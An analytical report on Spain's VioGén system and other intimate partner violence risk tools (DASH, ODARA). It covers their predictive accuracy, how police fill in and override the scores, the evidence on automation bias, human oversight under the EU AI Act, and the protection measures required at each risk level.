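# How police, health and social-service staff respond to automated intimate partner violence risk alerts

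## Risk tools for intimate partner violence and the people who receive their outputs

Intimate partner violence is physical, sexual, psychological or controlling abuse by a current or former partner. Police forces, hospitals and social services in several countries use standard tools to judge who is likely to suffer it. Some are printed lists of questions. Others are computer forms that turn ticked boxes into a risk level, and a few are programs that search old records for people who have not yet been asked about abuse. The output goes to a professional, often a busy one who did not design the tool and cannot see how it produced the result. The tool's effect then depends largely on what that professional does.

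VioGén, the Spanish Interior Ministry's national system for scoring and following intimate partner violence cases, is probably the most heavily used risk tool. It began in 2007, and the ministry renewed it as VioGén 2 in 2025. According to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026), police had made almost nine million assessments with it by December 2026, and the number of cases under police follow-up had grown from 55,000 in 2018 to 107,000. VioGén covers only women abused by a current or former male partner, because Spanish law defines gender violence that way. British tools cover a wider range of domestic abuse, including abuse by relatives.

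### What the tools predict

The meaning of "high risk" depends on which outcome a tool predicts. López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and Andrés-Pueyo (2016), in *Eficacia predictiva de la valoración policial del riesgo de la violencia*, note that most tools predict another physical or sexual assault, especially a serious one, while a few, such as the Danger Assessment, estimate the risk of homicide. The EPV-R, a scale that the Basque police use, predicts serious partner violence. VioGén's main forms cover the most, estimating the chance of any new act of gender violence. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia study, lists psychological abuse, threats and breaches of court orders among the acts that count.

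Some of these outcomes are far more common than others. López-Ossorio and colleagues followed a sample of women in Madrid. Within six months, 12% had made a new complaint against the same man, and the researchers classed about four fifths of those incidents as minor. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, as saying that about one woman in ten thousand is killed after reporting.

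Homicide also has different warning signs. Researchers working on VioGén found that only 13 of the 35 indicators on the police form had a statistically significant link to it. In 2019 the ministry therefore added a second calculation, the H-scale, which uses the same form to estimate the risk of very serious or lethal violence. It runs alongside the first calculation, and the two predictions can conflict.

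### Checklists, formulas and learned models

The simplest kind of tool is a checklist that a professional uses to grade a case. DASH, which most British police forces adopted from 2009, has 27 questions that an officer goes through with the victim before grading the case standard, medium or high risk. Guidance treats 14 or more "yes" answers as a sign of high risk, but the grade is the officer's judgement, and an officer may grade a case high on far fewer. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* oversimplifies this by describing it as adding up the "yes" answers.

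An actuarial tool calculates its result from fixed risk factors with a statistical formula and does not learn from new cases. It does not need a computer. COP's *EPV-R*, a test review from the Spanish psychologists' association, lists that scale as a paper-and-pencil instrument. VioGén uses software. After a complaint, an officer marks each indicator on the form as present, absent or unknown. The formula gives more weight to indicators that earlier studies had linked more closely to repeat violence, and the result falls into one of four bands: low, medium, high or extreme. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior keeps the weights secret. Its *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* calls VioGén an actuarial model. The order that governs VioGén, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), uses the more exact term "semi-actuarial", since officers may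 raise the level that the formula gives.

To build a machine-learning model, developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a program finds which patterns in the records are associated with those outcomes. Statisticians also fit actuarial formulas to past cases, so the two methods are less distinct than their names suggest. In practice, a machine-learning model can use far more material, including free text, and its rule is often too complex to write down on a page.

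In the Hindustan Times' *Can artificial intelligence spot domestic violence before it turns fatal?*, a developer of a recent hospital tool describes training three models on the medical records of 841 patients of a domestic abuse centre and more than 5,200 similar patients with no such history. The first model used the codes and tables in the record, the second used doctors' notes, and the third used both. The developers report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen abused patient above a randomly chosen patient from the comparison group. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The first model reached 0.85 and the second 0.87. These figures measure how well the models sort records, not how doctors respond to a flag.

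Much of what the press calls artificial intelligence in this field is a weighted questionnaire. López Ossorio described VioGén's formula to AlgorithmWatch as a "simple algorithm". In December 2020 the Spanish government announced that it was bringing artificial intelligence into VioGén, but it meant software to help analysts revise the weights. Academics and a ministry researcher published a test of a machine-learning version, which predicted better than the existing form, but ministry staff told Martínez Garay's team that this was an experiment and that they had no plan to use it. The 2025 order states that VioGén 2 has no machine learning and that its cut-off points do not change as cases come in. On 1 December 2026 the ministry announced a "new predictive model", still in development, with indicators such as attempted strangulation, assault during pregnancy and digital harassment. Either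 a weighted questionnaire or a machine-learning model could use such indicators.

### What comes out, and who reads it

The most common output is a risk level, and the officer who has just filled in the form sees it first. In Spain, each level immediately triggers a set of compulsory police protection measures and a deadline for the next assessment. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad sets this deadline at 72 hours for extreme risk, seven days for high and 30 days for medium. For low risk, it is 60 days if a court order is in force and 90 days if not. Specialist officers later go through a safety plan with the woman and must tell her the level and the main indicators behind it. Most cases are rated low risk. On 31 October 2026, the province of Málaga had 5,070 active cases, of which 4,504 were low risk, 537 medium, 28 high and one extreme, according to El Español's *Casi siete mujeres al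 día entran en el sistema VioGén en Málaga* (2026).

Judges and prosecutors receive a fuller report, which VioGén generates for the police file. It lists every indicator, marked yes, no or unknown, and the resulting risk level. If certain indicators occur together, the system adds a notice of "special relevance", which warns that the case could turn lethal and recommends further assessment at the court. Other notices concern children at risk and men with a record of violence against other women. Málaga had 456 cases of special relevance but only 29 cases rated high or extreme, so at any given time most cases with this notice are rated low or medium. After later reassessments, police notify the court only if the level has risen, so a judge may be looking at a level that police have since lowered.

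The special-relevance notice is an alert, a message or flag that a system sends to a professional because a case meets a set condition. Alerts can also appear on screen while staff are doing other work. VioGén 2 shows officers when a case that triggers no warning now has triggered one in the past, and hospital record systems can remind staff to ask a patient about abuse.

A ranked list, by contrast, can lead professionals to contact people who have not called them. Police in Queensland, Australia, planned a similar system, using a machine-learning program to identify the highest-risk offenders from police data. Officers would then knock on doors without any call for service. The Markup reported that the pandemic delayed the trial.

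Many people outside the police can also see VioGén's outputs. Martínez Garay lists prisons, forensic institutes, victim-support offices, regional social services and equality bodies among those with access, and in 2022 more than 39,000 people were authorised to use the system. Only police officers and, since 2020, forensic staff acting for a judge fill in the forms, so a social worker who looks up a case sees a risk level without having heard the account behind it. Some tools avoid this gap. Catalonia's RVD-BCN, for example, is for use in community services, where staff can assess the risk to women they see. *Evaluación del riesgo de violencia contra la pareja en servicios sociosanitarios* tested the accuracy of RVD-BCN's predictions with 321 women in five centres, but again did not study staff behaviour.

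### How often the tool is right: 407 cases in Madrid

López-Ossorio and colleagues published the first test of how well VioGén's form predicts new violence. They studied 407 women who had complained to the National Police in Madrid between November 2013 and January 2014, and looked for new complaints against the same man over the next three and six months. The form then had 16 risk factors and five risk levels. It placed 211 women at "no appreciable" risk, 157 at low, 38 at medium and one at high. To measure accuracy, the researchers combined the 196 women above the bottom level into a single at-risk group. Four fifths of that group were rated low, so a "positive" result in this study is very different from a high-risk alert.

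| Level from the form | New complaint within three months | No new complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some risk | 17 | 179 | 196 |
| No appreciable risk | 3 | 208 | 211 |
| Total | 20 | 387 | 407 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with a new complaint whom the tool had placed at risk, which was 17 of 20 (85%). Specificity is the share of women with no new complaint whom the tool had not placed at risk, which was 208 of 387 (53.7%).

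A police officer knows a woman's risk level but not whether she will make a new complaint, so the useful figures are the predictive values, which are calculated along the rows of the table. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who went on to make a new complaint, 17 of 196, or 8.7%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged women who did not, 208 of 211, or 98.6%. The paper prints 0.086 and 0.985 because it cut the decimals instead of rounding them. The other 179 flagged women are false positives, and the three unflagged women who complained again are false negatives.

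The 98.6% is high partly because few women made a new complaint. Classifying all 407 women as safe, without using the form, would have been correct for 387 of them, or 95.1%. The form did better than that. Of the women it rated at no appreciable risk, 1.4% made a new complaint, compared with 8.7% of the rest. But the 1.4% represents only three of 211 women, and if two more had returned to the police, sensitivity would have been 77%. The form's predictions also weakened over time. At six months, sensitivity was down to 61% and the AUC had fallen from 0.71 to 0.58, which the researchers call close to chance.

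So a tool can catch 17 of 20 and still be wrong about more than nine in ten of the women it flags. The reason is that the women with no new complaint outnumbered the others by about nineteen to one. The form wrongly flagged a little under half of that much larger group, and that was enough to swamp the 17. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of women who will suffer the outcome, the positive predictive value is

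*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

Positive predictive value falls as the base rate *p* falls, however good the tool. A later study of 7,147 complaints followed women for ten months and found a positive predictive value of 17%, twice the Madrid figure, although the AUC was only 0.62. The value was higher because 14.3% of the women had a new complaint over ten months, compared with 4.9% over three months in Madrid, so it does not indicate a better form.

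Homicide is so rare that even a very accurate tool would produce mostly false alarms. Martínez Garay gives the H-scale's published figures as a sensitivity of up to 84%, a specificity of about 60% and a positive predictive value of 19%, and notes that they come from the sample of old cases on which its designers built the scale. Together, these figures imply that roughly one case in ten in that sample was a homicide. At the real rate of about one in ten thousand, only about one in 4,800 of the scale's homicide warnings would be correct. Even a hypothetical tool with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

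Some of those false alarms may have been correct predictions. Police protect the women whom the form flags, and when protection prevents an assault, the prediction is counted as an error. One attempt to measure this effect compared protected women with 194 whose cases police had closed without protection despite finding some risk. The rate of repeat violence was 13.6% in the protected group and 38.7% in the other. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of protection, since the 194 were women whose cases a new complaint had reopened. Martínez Garay concludes that even if the comparison were accurate, at least 80% of positive ratings would be false. The same problem affects tests of human judgement. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, corrected for the chance that an officer's prediction changes the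 outcome, and still found that police in England and Wales predicted serious repeat abuse poorly, in some cases worse than chance.

The Madrid study counted only complaints, so the 387 include any woman whose husband beat her again but who told nobody. Around 70% of the women killed by partners in Spain had made no earlier complaint, and NCVPP's *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), a British police assessment, warns that many victims never report. If only half of the women in each row who suffered new violence complained, the true counts would be 34 and 6, sensitivity would still be 85%, and the positive predictive value would double to 17%. But if only one in four complained among the women whom police had placed at no appreciable risk, and still half among the others, the 3 complaints in the first group would represent 12 assaults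 and sensitivity would be 74%. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth.

### Automation bias, alert fatigue and complacency

False alarms on this scale affect what staff learn from experience. Whether an officer takes every flag seriously or ignores them all, the predicted violence will usually not happen.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence points against it. To show it, a researcher needs cases in which the professional had that other evidence and followed the output anyway. The cleanest method is to plant wrong scores in test cases, count how many people correct them, and compare the results with those of a group who judge the same cases without a score. A high rate of agreement between staff and tool does not prove automation bias. AlgorithmWatch reported critics' complaint that some Spanish officers rely blindly on the software.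 The critics may well be right, but the records don't distinguish an officer who considered a sensible risk level and agreed with it from one who accepted it without thinking.

Alert fatigue means that staff pay less attention to alerts over time because the alerts are frequent, often wrong or impossible to act on. Evidence of it would show the same staff responding less as they receive more alerts of unchanged quality. If nurses dismissed most reminders from the first week, fatigue does not explain it, but a lack of time or of anywhere to refer patients might.

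Staff are complacent when they check less or are less watchful because the output was reassuring. This would appear in work that no rule prescribes, such as an officer phoning a witness or rereading an old complaint. Detecting it would require comparing similar cases with different risk levels.

Arguments about women killed after a low rating tend to confuse three different failures. A woman whose husband has threatened to kill her may be too frightened to mention it, so the form rates her risk as low. The score is wrong, and better questions might have prevented the error. If no court order is in force, Spanish rules then allow the police up to ninety days before the next assessment, compared with thirty for a medium rating. An officer who waits the full ninety days is following a rule that provides less protection when the score is low, and may be worried about her the whole time. If she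 leaves a message and the officer doesn't respond because her rating is low, the officer is paying her less attention, which neither a better form nor a shorter deadline would necessarily fix.

A terrible outcome does not by itself prove that the risk score was wrong. About one in seventy of the Madrid women rated at no appreciable risk complained again, so some repeat complaints are expected at that level even if the ratings are accurate.

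It is hard to separate the effect of the rule from officers' own response to a risk level. Women scored just below and just above the line between low and medium risk are nearly alike, but the compulsory measures also change at that line. If women just below it get fewer visits, the rule alone could account for the difference. To look for complacency, a researcher would have to count only what officers did beyond what the rule required.

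## How police fill in risk forms and whether they change the score

In some forces, officers often leave the risk form blank, so they have no risk level to consider. Those who fill it in have to turn a frightened person's account into ticked boxes, which takes more judgement than is apparent from the completed form. In Spain, officers see the level the software calculates and may raise it. They reportedly leave it unchanged about 95% of the time, which critics take as proof that they defer to the software.

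### Whether officers use the form at all

Some of the most detailed figures come from New Brunswick, Canada, where police use the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA). This actuarial tool has 13 yes-or-no items on matters such as the suspect's criminal record, threats to kill and substance abuse. Each "yes" scores one point, and a total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk and 7 or more high risk. Earlier studies had found that ODARA predicts repeat violence by men at least moderately well, but researchers had scored those forms from files. Nobody had tested the scores that officers produce on duty.

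In *Use of the ODARA by police officers for intimate partner violence*, Ballucci, Campbell and Gill studied how officers used the ODARA, not how accurate it was. They examined 142 randomly chosen files from three police agencies, nearly all from 2015. Although representatives of the tool's developers had just trained officers across the province, officers had completed the form in only 60.3% of the cases. The rate was 90% at one agency, 64% at another and 32% at the third.

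The agency with the 90% rate had a family violence coordinator whose job included making sure officers completed the form. The agency with the 32% rate had a specialist domestic violence court in its area, and the researchers suggest that officers there may have expected someone to assess the risk for the court. Three agencies are too few to test either explanation. The second agency's true rate may also be higher than 32%, because the researchers could count only the forms they found in the files.

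Officers used ODARA more often when the violence was easy to see. They completed it in 84.2% of cases with a weapon and 70.6% of cases with physical violence. The rate was 67% for couples who were still together, which implies about 40% for those who had separated. This gap is worrying because VioGén's designers count a woman's recent decision to leave among the critical warning signs. The age, sex and ethnicity of the people involved made no measurable difference. Ballucci and colleagues contradict themselves on alcohol and drugs. They report a higher rate of use (76.4%) in their results when the suspect had taken either, but describe a lower one in their discussion. They also write that officers documented the assessment in "only 40%" of cases, which is probably a slip, since almost exactly that share had no form.

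Officers were right to leave some of the forms blank. The developers designed ODARA for incidents with physical contact or a credible death threat with a weapon in hand, but the province taught its officers a definition of partner violence that includes psychological and financial abuse. About a fifth of the files involved no physical assault, and the published percentages imply that officers completed the form in roughly a quarter of those. But they also left it blank in 29.4% of the physically violent cases, where policy probably required it. At the agency with the lowest completion rate, officers tended to keep the form for the more severe attacks, which means they were judging risk themselves before deciding whether to use the tool.

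Officers arrested the suspect in 70.2% of cases where they had used ODARA, compared with 26.8% where they had not. Suspects with higher scores were also more likely to be arrested (AUC 0.78). These associations do not show that the score persuaded officers to act, because a weapon or a visible injury makes both the form and the arrest more likely. The researchers also heard anecdotally that some officers fill in the form days later, or only once they have made an arrest or expect to make one. In such cases the score cannot have influenced the decision.

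A file with a high score and a prompt arrest looks the same whether the officer acted on the score or filled in the form after the arrest. This complicates any study of how staff respond to scores, because a researcher needs to know when the officer completed the form to tell the two cases apart.

### How the officer shapes the answers

Officers also influence what goes into the form. Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, studied how police in England and Wales complete DASH, the checklist from which an officer grades a case. They used a multilevel model, a statistical method that can separate differences between cases from differences between officers. The victim's recorded answers depended partly on which officer asked the questions. This "officer effect" was strongest for controlling and coercive behaviour and weakest for physical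 injuries. Observations of officers at work and interviews with first responders supported the statistical result.

This pattern makes sense because an officer can see a split lip, but needs patience, some privacy and the right follow-up question to find out that a man checks his wife's phone and decides whom she may visit. Two women with similar histories can therefore end up with different answers on their forms. With DASH, the officer who records the answers usually grades the case too, so a missed sign of control can distort both the answers and the grade. A formula would apply the same weights to every form, but it would not recover an answer the officer never obtained. Myhill and colleagues note that the problem also matters for predictive models built on police data. A model trained on old forms reflects the habits of the officers who completed them as well as the victims' circumstances.

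Martínez Garay and her team interviewed two Spanish policewomen, one from a complaints office and one with experience of protecting women after they have reported abuse. Both said that officers have to make a judgement to fill in nearly every indicator on the VioGén form, and that their prejudices inevitably affect that judgement. The head of the forensic assessment unit in Valencia agreed. Officers have to decide, for example, whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or how serious an assault was.

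The team gives the example of a woman who agrees to sex without protest because her earlier refusals led to ferocious shouting and insults. The man uses no force and makes no threat. Some officers would mark forced sex as present and others would not, depending on what they think is normal between couples. The ministry's guide describes each indicator and gives examples, but the policewomen thought no description could remove this kind of judgement. They praised the ministry's training but said there were not enough places for every officer. Two interviews are weak evidence for a claim about a national police system, but the claim fits the British finding, which rests on much more than interviews.

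The guide also tells officers not to read the indicators out like a questionnaire. They should let the woman tell her story, ask open questions that repeat her own words, and fill in the form from what she has said. Accounts from police stations suggest that officers do not always do this. AlgorithmWatch describes an officer going through the online form with a woman and ticking the boxes. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes an officer in Madrid clicking through 35 yes-or-no questions after Lobna Hemid reported her husband in 2022.

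A woman may struggle to answer the questions on the police risk form. Women interviewed in Valencia described shock, shame, fear of what the man would do next and uncertainty about whether to leave him. A forensic doctor who sees her days later may therefore assign a different risk level, and the Valencia team stresses that this does not mean the police did their work badly.

For its *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén between 2019 and 2021. Eticas had no access to the system or its data, so it relied on these and other interviews and on public records. More than 80% of the women described some problem with the form. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and ended up in hospital. Another recalled being asked "absurd questions" at a time when people are not thinking clearly and make mistakes.

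Eticas concludes that the information entered was poor or biased in 80% of cases, which is more than the interviews can show. An officer may tick the right box even if the woman finds the question confusing. The women also came from a network of survivors, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. The interviews do show how answers can be recorded incorrectly before the software calculates a score.

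### From the form to the recorded level in VioGén

The current procedure took effect on 30 June 2025. The officer who takes the complaint first searches VioGén for earlier cases involving the woman or the man. The officer must then complete the form before the woman leaves the station, and she is not allowed to fill it in herself. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad tells officers to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and colleagues who went to the scene, and to mark as few indicators as possible "unknown".

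The software then adds up the points and assigns a level. The current weights are secret, but Eticas reproduces the cut-off points of an older version of the form, VPR4.0, from work López Ossorio published in 2017. The lowest level in this table disappeared in 2025.

| Total points in VPR4.0 | Risk level |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9.353 | No appreciable risk |
| Above 9.353, up to 21.886 | Low |
| Above 21.886, up to 34.715 | Medium |
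| Above 34.715, up to 45.284 | High |
| Above 45.284 | Extreme |

The designers worked from 3,907 cases, using 60% to build the formula and the rest to test it. They identified 13 indicators as critical for homicide, including weapons, death threats and stalking, and doubled the weight of twelve. The thirteenth, the man's mental disorder, scored three points. They set the lowest cut-off to miss few women who would suffer new violence, even if that meant more false positives. They also chose the cut-offs so that most serious cases would fall in the upper levels and the number of women at each level would match the resources police had to protect them.

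These decimals suggest more precision than the answers can support. A single tick could raise a woman's score from 21 points, which was rated low risk, to 22, which was rated medium. If the item concerned jealousy or control, a different officer might not have ticked it.

Once the software has assigned a level, the officer may raise it but not lower it, even though the order describes the final decision as the officer's, taken "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. The order lets officers raise the level because of signs that the form's indicators do not capture, if this is necessary to protect the woman better. For example, an officer could raise it after learning that the man has just found out her new address, provided that no indicator already covers this, but has no clear ground for doing so merely because the formula seems to give too little weight to a death threat on the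 form. Specialist officers who reassess the case later may also raise the level but not lower it, though they may take account of information from other institutions as well.

For up to 72 hours, until the file goes to court, officers may complete the form again as often as they need to, and only the last version enters the file. This is useful because a neighbour may tell police something the next morning that the woman left out. But an officer who disagrees with the result could also change a doubtful answer to raise or lower the level without recording an override.

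The software can also raise the level. In the version introduced in 2019, it automatically moved a case up to medium or high if the main formula had rated it no appreciable or low risk but the H-scale showed a high risk of homicide. The result an officer saw therefore already included some of the increases that a worried officer might have made.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

According to a 2024 New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officials said that Spanish police accept the computer's risk scores about 95% of the time. In 2022, The Markup took the same figure from the Eticas audit but warned that the audit relied on limited data. Eticas refers in one passage to "our data", but it credits the figure to Jorge Zurita Bayona, who wrote a 2014 doctoral thesis on predicting the risk of violence against women.

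Zurita Bayona, whose figure is often quoted as an auditor's finding, was close to VioGén's developers. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about the system by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists him first among its collaborators, and López Ossorio later ran the system. This is no reason to doubt the figure, since he was probably better placed than anyone else to see the records.

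The figure is also old. The form had 16 risk factors at the time of the Madrid study in 2013–14, and the version that Eticas audited had 35. Officers' willingness to accept the result of one form is weak evidence of how they treat another. The officials who gave a figure of about 95% in 2024 may have made a new count or repeated the old figure. The newspaper's text includes neither the period covered nor the number of cases.

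Eticas mostly reports that the risk level stays unchanged in 95% of cases, but at one point it writes that 95% of officers decided not to change it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because if officers change one assessment in twenty, every officer who handles a few dozen cases may have changed some.

Whether the remaining 5% were all increases depends on the rule in force at the time. Eticas explains beside the figure that officers may only raise the level, but it is describing the system in 2022. Zurita Bayona wrote in 2014, when police worked under orders from 2007 and 2008, and the ministry issued new ones in 2016, 2019 and 2025. The changes he counted may therefore not all have been increases. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman at low risk and officers of the Guardia Civil, the national force that polices rural areas, recorded "no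 appreciable" risk without making further inquiries. In September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, found against the Interior Ministry for the poor protection she had received. Either the rule at the time allowed officers to lower the level, or these officers broke it.

### Why 95% agreement does not prove deference

Eticas considers it "clear" from the 95% figure that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and let the system decide for them. That may be true of many officers, but the figure would be the same if they thought for themselves in every case and agreed with the score just as often.

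Two hypothetical police stations each assess 1,000 women under a rule that lets officers raise the risk level but not lower it. Officers at the first station form their own view and raise the level whenever they think it is too low. Officers at the second doubt the level far more often but mostly keep their doubts to themselves.

| | First station | Second station |
|---|---|---|
| Officer agrees with the level | 900 | 700 |
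| Officer thinks it too high | 50 | 100 |
| Officer thinks it too low | 50 | 200 |
| Officer raises it | 50 | 50 |
| Level unchanged | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

In this invented example, officers who think the level is too low raise it every time at the first station and one time in four at the second. That rate is the useful measure, but it can't be worked out from the share of levels left unchanged. Where officers may raise the level but not lower it, that share also counts every case they consider overrated as acceptance.

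Agreement between the officer and the software is also less surprising than it sounds, because the software calculates the risk level from the officer's own answers. An officer who leaves the interview alarmed will probably mark more of the doubtful indicators as present, and the formula will return a higher level. The result therefore already reflects much of the officer's opinion. This weakens both the charge that officers blindly obey the software and the ministry's assurance that an officer checks the result, since officers are often checking for their own mistakes.

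Many officers may keep a low rating because they think it is right. At the end of 2021, about 87% of active cases were rated at the two lowest risk levels, and most women at those levels make no new complaint. An officer who agreed with nearly all of these ratings could be judging the cases accurately.

Heavy workloads could also explain this figure, even if officers don't trust the software. Eticas, citing a 2020 publication by Estévez Mendoza, reports that officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic increased their work, but says it has no data on how workload affects the women's protection. Tired officers may accept the result without thinking about it. Officers who consider changing it know that raising a case from low to medium gives their unit weeks of extra work, because each level has its own compulsory protection measures. The 2025 order instructs officers to inform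 their superiors when they cannot provide all the required measures, which suggests that the ministry expects this to happen.

The effect of blame is harder to predict. If a woman is attacked, an officer who raised her risk level can point to the extra protection, and one who left it unchanged can point to the software. Fear of blame could therefore lead a cautious officer to raise the level in every doubtful case or in none. It gives officers a clearer reason not to set the level lower than the software did, especially after the 2020 judgment against the ministry.

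Lobna Hemid told police that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. Officers accepted the software's low rating, and he killed her seven weeks later. A case like this is not enough to show automation bias, because the Star does not report why the officers accepted the rating. We would also need to know what they made of her account, whether anything pointed to greater danger than the form recorded, and whether they would have judged her case more serious without a score.

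Better records could separate these explanations with little extra work. The simplest change would be to have officers enter their own risk level before the software shows its result. The records would then show how often officers disagree with the software, whether they rate the risk higher or lower, and how often they accept its result anyway. Entering their own level first might also make officers more independent, so the ministry would do well to try the change in some stations and compare them with others.

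Researchers could tell whether officers revise their answers after seeing the risk level if the system saved a timestamped copy of every version of the form. If officers do this to reach a particular result, unusually many total scores should fall just above a cut-off and unusually few just below it. If officers also recorded their reason for each override, researchers could see whether they had new information or distrusted the formula. Researchers could test the effect of workload by comparing the same officers on busy and quiet shifts, as long as the cases were similar.

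Comparing the original police form with one completed by a second assessor would also help show how far the answers depend on who fills them in. Forensic doctors can complete the same VioGén form for a judge, and did so 117 times between late March 2021 and the end of March 2022. The sample would be small, and it would be unusual because judges say they request these assessments mainly when they have serious doubts, when the risk level is high or extreme, or when the violence is habitual. None of this evidence would be as direct as planting wrong scores in test cases, but police could collect most of it during their ordinary work.

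### Whether officers would do better than the score

Criticism of the 95% figure assumes that officers should overrule the software more often, which would help only if their corrections were usually right. Ballucci and colleagues cite several studies, including one on detention decisions, in which professionals who departed from a validated tool predicted future offending less accurately than the tool did.

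Evidence on partner violence is similar. In 2021 Jeffrey Grogger, Tom Kirchmaier and two colleagues compared officers' DASH grades with statistical predictions for cases from Greater Manchester Police. The grades were less accurate than a simple rule based only on the overall rate of repeat violence. A machine-learning model that used the answers to the DASH questions did better than the officers, if missing a dangerous case is considered worse than raising a false alarm. A model that used two years of criminal records did better still, and adding the DASH answers improved it very little. Grogger and Kirchmaier's later work with Jordan also found that officers were poor predictors.

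The Manchester comparison measured accuracy and did not test how officers would respond to a model's prediction. Its result counts against checklists that officers grade, but not against every override. The officers in Manchester were judging whole cases, whereas officers using VioGén are meant to correct the score for facts that the form has no room for. A person is most likely to add something there, because a formula cannot use a fact that nobody has entered. If DASH answers vary with the officer who records them, that could also be one reason why they added so little predictive accuracy beyond the criminal records.

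To check whether Spanish officers have good reason to raise risk levels, researchers could take women given the same level by the software and compare those whose level an officer raised with those whose level stayed the same. If the first group suffered more new violence despite the extra protection, the officers had probably noticed a risk the software had missed. If both groups suffered the same amount, the result would be hard to interpret, because the officers might have been wrong, or they might have been right and the protection might have worked.

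### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and can disregard or reverse that output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, which the National Law Review described that month, postponed these duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

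It is debatable whether VioGén falls under the Act. Martínez Garay's team thinks the current version, VioGén 2, does not. They read the Act's definition of an AI system as requiring some ability to adapt after deployment, and VioGén 2 does not learn from new cases. Of the three Spanish tools they studied, they think only VeriPol, which looks for false robbery reports, meets the definition.

The Act refers to a system that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never changes could still be covered. Whether the Act covers VioGén probably depends more on another part of the definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate its output. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. VioGén is hard to classify because its designers derived weights from thousands of past cases and then adjusted some of them by expert judgement.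 If the new predictive model that the ministry is developing uses machine learning, there will be much less doubt that the Act covers it.

If the Act applies, the ministry would have to defend the rule that officers may raise a level but never lower it, because under Article 14 overseers should be able to reverse an output where that is appropriate and proportionate. It would have a reasonable defence, since wrongly lowering a level may leave a woman without protection she needs, which is more serious than the police time wasted by wrongly raising one. Martínez Garay's team adds that police protection of the woman barely affects the rights of the man she has accused. They would judge the rule differently if a court used the level automatically to restrict his freedom.

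## Low scores: errors, reduced protection and reduced attention

When a man kills a woman whom Spanish police had rated low risk, critics tend to blame the algorithm. The rating may have been wrong. It also determined how much protection police had to give her, and it may have affected how seriously people took her next call for help.

### What police must do at each level

The 2025 order from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad sets compulsory measures for each risk level, and each level adds to the measures required at the levels below it.

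| Level | For the woman | Concerning the man |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Advice, a 24-hour police number, referral to victim services, contact in person or by phone | Request to hand in his weapons if he has a licence |
| Medium | Face-to-face interview, occasional patrols near her home, work and children's school, escort to court if she may be in danger | Regular checks that he is obeying any court measures |
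| High | Discussion of a move to a safer address if police have not found him | Frequent random surveillance, occasional interviews, request to prosecutors for an electronic tag |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, surveillance at her children's school | Intensive control of his movements |

The list for low risk starts with the advice and help that police offer any other citizen. Officers must also keep in contact with the woman, but a phone call is enough if they lack the staff to visit.

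Regular checks that a man is obeying a restraining order begin only at medium risk. If a court has issued an order in a low-risk case, officers must explain it to him, go with him to collect his belongings and tell the woman about any prison leave, but the list does not require them to check periodically that he is staying away from her.

For women at medium risk or above, specialist officers must make the first reassessment within 15 days of the original assessment. For women at low risk, this deadline applies only if the court has granted protective measures. Later reassessments follow at the intervals described earlier, up to 90 days apart for a low-risk woman without a court order.

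These intervals are maximums. Officers must reassess the risk whenever they learn something that could affect it, and must complete the full initial form again after a new complaint or a breach of a court order. If a woman rated as low risk calls to say that her husband has found her new address, the officer can't wait until the next scheduled date to reassess.

### When police may close a case

A low level also makes it easier for police to close a case, which ends their direct monitoring of it. They may close it if no court measure is in force and the officer judges that the conditions for another assault are clearly absent. Before closing it, police must have contacted the woman at least once, preferably in person, and reassessed her after the court decided against protective measures.

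Martínez Garay explains that under the 2019 rules, police could routinely close cases at "no appreciable risk" but could close low-risk cases only exceptionally. The 2025 order merged the two levels and put closure at low risk under its general rules. El País' *Dos agresores reincidentes en los 13 asesinatos de 2026* (2026) still describes closure at low risk as exceptional.

Police may also close a low- or medium-risk case if the woman repeatedly refuses protection and no court measure is in force. They have to ask why she is refusing and try to find help that would let the protection continue. According to El País, a case that has ever been high or extreme risk can't be closed for this reason.

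Since 2024 some cases have first gone through "supervised closure", which lasts at least six months and begins with an interview. It covers women rated medium risk or above in the previous six months, women who made at least two more complaints in the six months after the first, and cases that have ever had a special-relevance or child-at-risk notice. Officers may add other cases, so a woman whom the form has always rated low risk, and who has none of these warnings on file, gets the extra period only if an officer thinks she needs it.

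If police closed the case because the man was in prison or abroad, they reassess the woman's risk when he comes back. They reopen the case only if the result is medium or higher, unless a court measure is still in force. The order requires a fuller assessment, normally with an interview, if he was in prison for gender violence and the case had ever carried a special-relevance notice.

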